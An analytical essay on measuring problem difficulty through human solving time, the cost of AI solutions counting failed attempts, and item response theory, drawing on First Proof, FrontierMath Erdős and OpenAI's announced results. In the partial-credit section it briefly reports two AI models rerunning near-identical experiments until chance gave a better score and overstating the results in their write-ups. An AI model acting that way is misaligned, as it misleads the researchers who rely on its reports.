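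The time people need to solve a problem depends on the tools they have. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which METR assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Anyone timing mathematicians today would have to specify which AI assistant they may use, and the result would be out of date within months.

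### The people who fail

METR bases its task lengths only on the times of people who succeeded. In the original study, the average excluded the time of anyone who gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, which matters most for the hardest tasks.

Suppose that people have a constant chance per hour of finishing a task, and that attempts end after eight hours. Three tasks of very different difficulty would then produce these results:

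| Average time to finish with no limit | Share of people who finish within eight hours | Geometric mean of the successful times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 86% | 1.7 hours |
| 40 hours | 18% | 2.8 hours |
| 400 hours | 2% | 2.9 hours |

The third task takes ten times as long as the second, but the people who succeeded took almost the same time on both, so nearly all the information about difficulty is in the share of people who failed.

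In METR's data the effect is moderate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks take people longer than they had seemed to. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of any one model's time horizon. The doubling time could also change if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether they had.

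Everyone who has tried to solve an open problem has failed, so there are no successful times to average. The method can give only a lower limit on the problem's length, based on the hours people have already spent on it.

Even after someone solves a problem, the time they spent on it can understate its difficulty. Suppose a hundred mathematicians start work on a conjecture at once, and each would need ten years of full-time work on average, again with a constant chance of success. The first solution would arrive after about five weeks on average. The solver could truthfully report five weeks of work, but the hundred mathematicians would together have spent about ten years. The winner's time gets shorter as more people try, even though the problem is just as hard.

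### Litt's objection

Litt would not favor working time as a measure of difficulty even if the records were complete. When Epoch AI asked whether he liked the metric, he replied, "To be honest, not really." He gave the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have about an hour and a half per problem. He thinks many professional mathematicians would take longer because they would fiddle around and be less motivated than contestants. Contest problems also call for a very constrained set of techniques, while in research "you try everything".

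Researchers can partly address this objection by choosing one kind of person and paying them for speed, as METR did. This should reduce the differences in motivation.

The point about techniques is harder to answer. Contestants know that their problem has a solution, that it uses methods they have studied, and that they are expected to find it in 90 minutes. A researcher knows none of this and may spend most of the time on approaches that could never have worked. The total time depends heavily on what the solver tries first, and a hint that a short proof exists could save weeks. Litt also says that he often has to "marinate" in a problem for months before the solution comes, sometimes in the middle of the night, and it is unclear how much of that time should count as working time.

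Litt nevertheless used working time in the same interview. He compared the open problems that AI had solved by then to ones a strong high school student or undergraduate would solve in a couple of hours, and he said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. Difficulty is hard to discuss without some such shorthand, and later trials could also test his claim about six-month tasks as a prediction.

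### First Proof

First Proof comes close to timing people on research mathematics, because its contributors had already solved their problems but not published the answers.

In the first round, in February 2026, the organizers published ten problems, gave everyone a week to try them with any AI system, and then released the human proofs, none longer than five pages. They did not grade the results, so there is no official score. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it could be hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. An introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes an account in which several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues with human input, which the rules did not allow. Litt told Scientific American that he had expected public models to produce two or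 three clearly correct solutions, and that ten would have been very surprising.

For the second round, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built on top of public models. Each system had 24 hours for ten new problems and no human help. Referees who did not know which system had written a solution rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. They considered an error minor if they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution, and the top two ratings counted as a pass.

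Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best solutions to two others needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the last, which was in metric geometry. The best system, ProofCouncil, produced passing solutions to six problems. It submitted nothing for a seventh because of a technical fault, and the organizers think it would probably have passed. This explains the "six or seven" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the system from the University of California, Los Angeles, each produced five passing solutions. Princeton's system produced one, but its team says a fault corrupted the run.

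Before the test, the organizers had asked contributors to write down how hard their problem was, for example by saying how long it took to solve. Six gave a time that can be set against the results:

| Problem | Human time | Passing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3–4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
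| Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student (an estimate) | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic differential equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4–5 months | 2 of 3 |

The two quickest problems for people were also the ones AI systems solved most often. Among the other problems, those that took people longer were not consistently harder for AI. The lattice problem had taken Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy four to five months of serious effort, not far short of Litt's six, yet two of the three systems that submitted a solution produced an essentially flawless one. The metric geometry problem had probably taken Larry Guth the equivalent of three or four full working days, and no system solved it. Across the 15 possible pairs of problems, the one that took people longer had the lower pass rate in nine, the higher in five, and the same in one, which is only slightly better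 than guessing.

Six problems are too few to show whether human working time measures difficulty, especially since three of the four systems relied mainly on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, and so did not fail independently. The organizers' choice of problems may also have weakened the relationship. They tested several AI models on the candidates and dropped two that the models could quickly reduce to known results. They also accepted only problems with a human proof of at most eight pages.

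The human times also differ in kind. Guth was recalling work he did as a postdoc. The team behind the stochastic problem wrote that four to five weeks was enough only because its members had the right mix of knowledge. One referee thought an expert in certain earlier papers could have solved the computability problem in a few hours instead of several days.

Richard Schwartz's geometry problem, which is not in the table, shows how large this effect can be. It is a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, which he proved after working on it on and off for about four years. He expected that a good graduate student who knew that proof would solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three AI systems solved the problem, all by adapting the argument in his published paper. The shorter time is the relevant one for a solver that has read the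 paper, so the four years he spent on the conjecture are almost no guide to how hard the new problem was for these systems.

The combinatorial topology problem illustrates Litt's point about what the solver tries first. The contributors spent two to three hours trying to prove that a certain kind of space always has a particular property. Then they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. If they had looked for a counterexample first, the recorded time would have been much shorter.

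First Proof removes one obstacle to measuring human time, because someone has solved each of its problems. But it leaves out failed attempts, since a question that a mathematician gives up on after five months never becomes a First Proof problem. To include these attempts, contributors would have to log their hours from the time they start work on a question, and report the questions they abandon as well as those they solve. The organizers planned a third round for August to October 2026, which would have been an opportunity to try this.

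### Tasks with partial credit

A proof usually passes or fails, but in much of AI research a method has a score, and an AI system can get part of the way to a human result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of this kind that Epoch AI published in October. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. The measure was the share of the human gain:

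$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AI's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{human method's score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Fable 5 reached 2%. Owen and Bye consider Fable 5's technique no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one gave a better number by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results.

The share of the human gain that a model achieves can reveal differences that a pass rate would hide. Both models failed to match the human method, so each would have a pass rate of zero. But the share depends a good deal on how the graders calculate it. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain, though it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules.

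The same two models rank in the opposite order on another task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports on AI agents that tried to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. If the share of the gap closed measured difficulty, Epoch AI's task would be about twice as hard as the speedrun for Sol and about forty times as hard for Fable 5. The budgets and rules also differed, which may account for part of these ratios.

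Equal shares do not represent equal amounts of work either. Fable 5 closed about 41% of the speedrun gap in its first 24 hours and needed much of the following week to close another 41%. The endpoints of the gap can also change. Prime Intellect explains that the public leaderboard accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, while Prime Intellect's own stricter check gave 3,290. Starting from the leaderboard's figure would lower Sol's share from 36% to 32%. A new human record would lower every model's share, even though the models' results stayed the same.

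When research has no natural score, people have to judge how far an AI system got. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a team centered at Princeton gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the output. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls these tests "shadow evaluations" because the agent shadows a study that people have already done. With six days and thousands of dollars of computing, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. As in First Proof, a human answer existed and the agents could not look it up. Knowing how many hours the original research took would have helped readers compare the grades with human time.

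All these tests need a finished human result to mark the 100% point, and an open problem has none. A conjecture can sometimes serve as the endpoint instead. For example, OpenAI's October result on the zeta function covered a quarter of the critical strip when measured against the Riemann hypothesis, but that does not mean it was a quarter as hard to prove as the hypothesis.

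## Does the cost of an AI solution measure difficulty?

One possible measure of a problem's difficulty is its cost, meaning the tokens, money or machine time that a stated model needs to reach a solution that someone has checked. Human solving time can't be measured for a problem that no person has solved, but an AI system's effort is easy to record because the company running it counts every token, including those in failed attempts. If a model typically needs $200 to solve one problem and $1,500 to solve another, the second is harder for that model.

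### Dollars in place of years

The survival methods for the ages of conjectures also work for costs. An attempt that reaches its spending limit without a solution is censored, because we know only that a solution would have cost more than the limit. The hazard rate becomes the chance of a solution per dollar. If it is constant, the best estimate of a problem's expected cost is

$$\frac{\text{money spent on all attempts}}{\text{number of solutions}}$$

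This estimate should include the money spent on failures, because leaving it out can make problems look far too easy. In the trial on integer-sequence conjectures, Adamczewski reports that the conjectures Claude Opus 4.8 resolved cost an average of $10 each, and that no resolution by any model cost more than $47. But Opus 4.8 also failed on 345 conjectures, typically after using the full $50 budget. It therefore spent about $18,700 in total, or $127 for each of the 147 conjectures it resolved.

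The two averages also suggest that the conjectures differ in difficulty. If all of them had the same constant chance of being resolved per dollar spent, with an expected cost of $127, the ones resolved within $50 would have cost about $24 on average. They actually cost $10 on average, as we would expect if a group of easy conjectures was solved first. The share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued, going from $50 to $500 would add about as many solutions as going from $5 to $50, so each additional dollar would produce about a tenth as many.

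Adamczewski warns that a spending curve like this is only an approximation, because the models could take their budgets into account. The first $50 of a $200 attempt may therefore differ from a $50 attempt, just as a student may work differently in the first hour of a four-hour exam than in a one-hour exam.

### The trial on 68 Erdős conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős (FME) provides the best public data on what hard problems cost to solve. Bloom chose its conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his website. He required that a solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no upper limit on difficulty.

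He also tried to choose problems whose solutions would not immediately settle one another. The exception is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and FME has a separate conjecture for each, so a proof of one would disprove the other two. Seven other problems concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom think it possible, though very surprising, that a single new insight could settle all seven. The 68 costs are therefore not quite independent.

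Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but could use Lean, algebra software, and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none.

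Even this score depended on which prices were used. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI's software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The actual prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that had apparently stopped at $300 had really used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and stopped counting a third resolution because it had cost $405. This lowered the score from three conjectures to two, although the proofs and the model were the same. The model's budget tool had also shown about $160 when the model had really spent $300, so the model may have paced its work differently, which recalculating the costs could not correct.

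Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varying the software. The combined record, which includes the benchmark run, covers five resolved conjectures:

| Problem | What it asks | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can the largest of $n$ whole numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
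| 74 | Can a graph that is very close to two-colorable need infinitely many colors? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the pairwise sums of $n$ whole numbers? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast can the number of edges grow in a graph that avoids a given pattern? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

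Problem 1 is probably Erdős's oldest open problem. It dates from 1931, when he was 18. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

### The price of one solution

The benchmark run, under the $300 limit, cost roughly $20,000 and resolved two conjectures, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five, or about $44,000 each.

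A third calculation is closer to what happened in the benchmark run. Most attempts went well past $300, so the run cost about $37,000 at actual prices. It resolved three conjectures if we include problem 1, which works out to about $12,000 each.

All three figures depend on which conjectures were in the collection and how money was spent on them, so none gives the cost of any single conjecture. The average rose to $44,000 partly because the later attempts repeated some problems that the model had already solved, and partly because most of the money went to conjectures that stayed unsolved. If Bloom had added 68 hopeless problems to the list, the cost per resolution would have doubled, but problem 74 would have been just as easy.

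The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Someone who reported only the cheapest success on each conjecture could truthfully say that GPT-6 Astra had resolved five significant Erdős problems for about $1,600.

The same ambiguity affects the earlier project that resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) puts the "per-problem cost" at a few hundred dollars. If that means $300 for every problem attempted, each resolution cost about $12,000, but if it means $300 for each of the nine resolved, it leaves out the cost of the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, and that only four of those were unambiguously resolved. Counting only those four would raise the cost per resolution from $12,000 to about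 $26,000.

### Separating difficulty from luck

The cost of solving the same problem can vary between attempts. The most expensive solution to problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. The ratio was 3.4 for problem 1 and 1.6 for problem 126.

The average solution cost $159 for problem 74 and $211 for problem 126, a small difference compared with the variation within problem 74. The solution of problem 74 was cheaper in 17 of the 24 possible pairs of one solution from each problem. If the two problems were equally hard, we would still see a split at least this uneven about 35% of the time, so these data do not establish which is harder for the model.

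Problems 74 and 126 differ much more clearly from the other three. Every solution to these two cost $271 or less, while every solution to the others cost at least $363. The model also never failed on these two, but it failed on half its attempts at problem 1 and on two of three attempts at each of the remaining two.

To include those failures in the expected cost, we need to know how much money each one used. The published table gives costs only for the successes, but some of the missing amounts follow from the protocol. Problems 548 and 571 both failed in the benchmark run, so one attempt at each used at least $545. The later attempts generally had larger budgets. If every failure on the three harder problems used $550, which is probably too low, the estimates are:

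| Problem | Average cost of a success | Expected cost, counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | $159 | $159 |
| 126 | $211 | $211 |
| 1 | $895 | about $1,440 |
| 548 | $363 | about $1,460 |
| 571 | $617 | about $1,720 |

Judged by the cost of its one success, problem 548 looks less than half as hard as problem 1. When the cost of failed attempts is included, the two look about equally hard. Problem 548 also shows how luck can affect cost, because the model failed in an attempt that cost at least $545 and then succeeded in another for $363. Changes to the software may explain part of that difference.

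These estimates are still very uncertain. Under a constant hazard, the precision depends on the number of successes:

| Successes | 95% range for the true expected cost, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 2 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 6 | 0.51 to 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.59 to 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.72 to 1.5 |

Most reported costs of AI solutions are the cost of a single success. With no other information, a single success for $617 is consistent with an expected cost anywhere from about $170 to $24,000.

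Assuming a constant hazard may be too pessimistic here. It implies that the standard deviation of a problem's costs is about equal to their average, but the standard deviation is about half the average for problem 74 and about a fifth for problem 126. One likely reason is that every success includes writing a complete Lean proof, which sets a minimum cost. A few attempts might therefore give a more precise estimate of a problem's cost than the table suggests, at least for problems that the model always solves.

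For the unsolved conjectures, the data give only a lower limit on expected cost. If the hazard per dollar is $k$, the expected cost is $1/k$, and the chance that $D$ dollars produce no solution is $e^{-kD}$, which falls below 5% when $kD$ exceeds 3. We can therefore rule out expected costs below about $D/3$. Three failed attempts at $550 each total $1,650, so a conjecture with that record probably has an expected cost above $550. That limit is too low to show that the conjecture is harder than problems 1, 548 and 571, which the model solved. Some of the 56 unsolved conjectures may be barely harder than those three, while the model may be unable to solve others however much is spent.

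Repeated solutions to the same problem may use different arguments, so their costs may not measure the same thing. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126, while the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. A problem with several workable arguments may be cheap to solve because there are more ways to succeed, even if each argument is hard to find.

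### Ten results for $2,000

Companies' announcements give much less information about cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the August 2026 announcement of ten results by an internal version of Astra, states that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. That averages about $200 per result, far below the $10,000 or $44,000 for FME. The fairer comparison is with the average cost of a successful attempt in FME, which is also higher, at about $330.

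Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post named after the announcement, misread the figure as $2,000 for each problem, which is ten times too high. More importantly, he noticed that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had spent similar sums on without success. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as confirming that the company tried other major problems and failed, though it "didn't spend a lot on each problem". OpenAI calls the ten results a selection.

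Suppose OpenAI tried 100 problems at $200 each and got ten results. Including the failed attempts, each result would have cost $2,000. If it tried 1,000 problems to get those ten results, each would have cost $20,000, twice the figure for the FME benchmark run. The announcement doesn't rule out either case.

The $2,000 also covers only part of the work. After the model had found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. In FME, by contrast, the $300 for an attempt has to cover the Lean proof as well.

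Formalizing a proof can cost more than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture. The AI's disproof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that a paper can cite but the Lean library lacked. Two problems whose arguments are equally hard to find could therefore have very different costs in FME, depending on which theorems volunteers have already added to the library.

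### The Navier–Stokes result

The largest reported effort went into the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents, all running an internal model, proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

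If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The real figure is probably lower because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes, out of about 300 billion for all the problems it tried.

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This estimate leaves out the text the agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is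 consistent with the estimate.

On these figures, the Navier–Stokes result cost over 30,000 times as much as the average August result, but that doesn't show that the problem was 30,000 times as hard. OpenAI prioritized speed over cost, and the cost of one success is weak evidence of what a second would cost. Even if the model were fixed and each further dollar had the same chance of producing a solution, $6.5 million would be compatible with an expected cost from about $1.8 million to $250 million.

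During the effort, OpenAI switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available. It also gave the agents a solution to a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours, or at most 5,000 agent-hours. It is unclear whether the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution should include that work. Leaving it out gives the cost of an easier task, in which the solver starts with the Euler solution.

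Outside information may have helped too. OpenAI began after hearing rumors that two of the prize problems had been solved, and a solver who believes a solution exists may persist for longer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether their unpublished work had influenced OpenAI's effort. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see that work before it was released, but that it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, OpenAI's spending leaves out the pair's contribution to the solution.

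OpenAI's other attempts are hard to use as evidence of difficulty, even as lower limits. The company had started agents on every open prize problem, then moved them to Navier–Stokes because the Euler result made that problem look the most promising. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that problems dropped early are no harder or easier than those that remain, which fails when a company drops the problems that look least likely to be solved. Counting those attempts as ordinary censored ones would make the prize problems look cheaper to solve than they are.

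### Money, tokens and hours

The same work can seem more or less difficult depending on whether it is measured in dollars or tokens. Dollar costs depend on a company's prices, as the correction to GPT-6 Astra's score showed. Counting tokens avoids this, but tokens from different models do not represent equal amounts of work. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on randomly sampled conjectures in three passes. From the second pass to the third, the median number of output tokens fell from about 34,500 to 29,000, while the median cost rose about fourfold, from $0.41 to $1.71.

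The number of hours a solution takes depends on how many agents work at once. The solutions to problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, with an average of about 11, and a single attempt cost $159 on average. If Adamczewski and Bloom had started all six attempts together and stopped when the first one finished, they would have had a solution in five hours for about $430, assuming that each attempt spent money at a steady rate. The problem would then look half as hard measured in hours but almost three times as hard measured in dollars. "88 hours" is therefore almost meaningless without "10,000 agents", and the dollar cost of a massively parallel effort probably overstates what would be needed by one that ran fewer agents for longer.

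None of these units fully covers ordinary computing. An AI system may write a search program that runs for weeks on other machines before finding a solution, and the token bill would cover only writing the program. This is why Epoch AI would discount a solution that relied on a month of supercomputer search. FME limits the problem by capping working time at 72 hours, but its $300 covers only the model's tokens. A cheap solution to a problem that suits computer search may have used far more computing than its price reflects.

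### Holding the model fixed

Cost is a much better measure when the same model makes repeated attempts on every problem, with the same tools, budget and price list, and when the researchers publish the cost of the failures. Changes in prices and models then don't affect the comparison, and the repeated attempts give an idea of how much luck matters. The FME benchmark run meets all of these conditions except repeated attempts. Its later attempts include repeats but vary the budget and software.

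Researchers could also run such a trial months after a solution was published, as long as they still had access to a model whose training data ends before the publication date. With no internet access, the model could attempt the problem without knowing the answer, and researchers could measure what the attempt cost. This is an advantage over timing people, since specialists can hardly avoid reading a published solution.

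The expense of repeated attempts would limit how precisely anyone could estimate a problem's expected cost. Ten successes on problem 74 would cost about $1,600 and would give an estimate accurate to within roughly a factor of two. Ten on problem 548 would cost perhaps $15,000. If the model never solved a conjecture, more spending would only raise the lower limit on its expected cost. Cost therefore gives precise values for problems that a model solves easily but very little information about the hard ones, which matter most for tracking progress.

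Even a precise cost applies only to the model that produced it. The four other models in FME, at $300 each, failed on problems 74 and 126, which GPT-6 Astra solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra's high costs did not last either. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, 12 more than GPT-6 Astra had resolved across all its attempts. Many of them came from OpenAI's October release, whose results each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time on average, according to Leech and colleagues. A second model would have to go through the same trial before anyone could tell whether the same problems are expensive for it or all of them are merely cheaper.

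## Can difficulty be inferred from which systems solve which problems?

Exam designers use item response theory, a family of statistical models, to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together from the record of who solved what. AI systems can take the place of the students. In the simplest of these models, the Rasch model, a solver of ability $\theta$ has odds $e^{\theta - \beta}$ of solving a problem of difficulty $\beta$, so raising the difficulty by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, divides the odds by three.

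### From results to a scale

Suppose that three AI models each try three problems 20 times, with these invented results:

| | Problem W | Problem X | Problem Y | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | −1.1 |
| Model B | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| Model C | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1.1 |
| Estimated difficulty | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | |

These abilities and difficulties fit the results exactly. Model B's ability equals problem X's difficulty, so B should solve X half the time. Model C's ability is 2.2 above problem W's difficulty, which gives odds of nine to one, or 18 successes in 20 attempts. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions.

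The method also works when some results are missing. If only A had tried W and only C had tried Y, both problems would have a solve rate of 50%, but the method would still rate Y as harder. A and C both tried X, and C did much better, which puts C 2.2 above A and therefore Y 2.2 above W. Without a problem that both models had tried, nobody could compare W with Y.

### Ho and colleagues' common scale

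Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used overlaps of this kind to compare whole benchmarks. They predicted the score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where the slope $\alpha$ controls how quickly scores rise with capability. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

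On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The models' scores also agreed fairly well with METR's time horizons, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of those horizons. This agreement supports the ranking of the models more than the difficulty estimate for any particular benchmark.

The difficulty estimates were least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models had done well on them and most scores fell where the curve is nearly flat. With a slope of 1, a score of 0.1% instead of 1% raises the estimated difficulty by 2.3 units, or about four years of progress at the rate they measured.

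Epoch AI now maintains a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Its *Methodology* says the index includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores closer to 0% or 100% do little to separate one model from another.

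Because each benchmark has its own slope, the order of difficulty can depend on the model. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore harder than WeirdML for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one, even though the index gives each model a single ability score.

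It is also debatable whether gaps of the same size on the scale are equivalent. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modeling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. So even a good fit would give better evidence for ranking two problems than for saying that one is twice as hard as the other.

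### Where open problems break the method

Suppose the three invented models also try a fourth problem, Z, 20 times each and never solve it. For a difficulty $\beta$, the chance of 60 failures is

$$\prod_{\text{models}} \left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta - \beta}}\right)^{20}$$

The best-fitting difficulty is infinite, as it is for any unsolved problem. But if $\beta$ were less than about 3.3, the chance of every system failing would be below 5%. This gives a lower limit on the difficulty that is 2.2 above the difficulty of problem Y.

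Software may still produce a finite difficulty for a problem that no model can solve, but the number will depend on the choice of settings, such as the minimum score and the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues added a small penalty for extreme values, and Epoch AI raises any score of zero to 0.1% before fitting. By the index's formula, a model with an expected score of 0.1% is 86 points below a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, or 33 points below one with ARC-AGI's. If the expected score were 0.01%, the gaps would be 115 and 44 points.

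FME comes closer than most trials to the table the method needs, since five models attempted the same 68 conjectures under the same rules. But only two of the 340 attempts succeeded, both by GPT-6 Astra, so the Rasch model can't give any of the conjectures a finite difficulty. The four models that solved nothing get an ability of minus infinity, which leaves only GPT-6 Astra's single attempt at each conjecture to estimate difficulty from. Relative to GPT-6 Astra's ability, the two conjectures it solved then look infinitely easy and the other 66 infinitely hard.

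FME lacks problems of intermediate difficulty. The same models do very well on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers. The scores below for the first two models come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the third model's score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FME |
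|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 3% |

GPT-6 Astra's probability of success was 98% on Tier 4 and about 3% on FME. Part of this gap comes from the format, because Tier 4 requires only a final answer, while FME requires a complete Lean proof produced for at most $300. There are no problems in between, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to mathematical difficulty.

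Later models may have read published solutions in training, which removes links that did exist. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out conjectures resolved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This is fair to the earlier models, but it removes the problems on which they differed. Excluding the 17 conjectures solved by late October 2026 would leave 51, on which all five original models had scored zero. If a later model solved ten of those 51, we would know it was better than the original five, but not by how much. GPT-6 Astra would also look no better than GPT-5.5.

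Models also become unavailable for testing. Epoch AI could not include Gemini 3 Pro in its trial on the hypergraph problem because Google had retired it. Even so, the trial is one of the few in which several generations of models tried the same open problem under the same conditions.

### One ability or several?

The Rasch model assumes that if one solver is better than another on any problem, it is better on every problem. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving each problem its own slope does not relax this assumption. The assumption is false for people, since an expert in knot theory may be unable to solve a problem about prime numbers.

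For AI models, a single scale of ability is a better approximation than one might expect, because a model that ranks high in one field usually ranks high in others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

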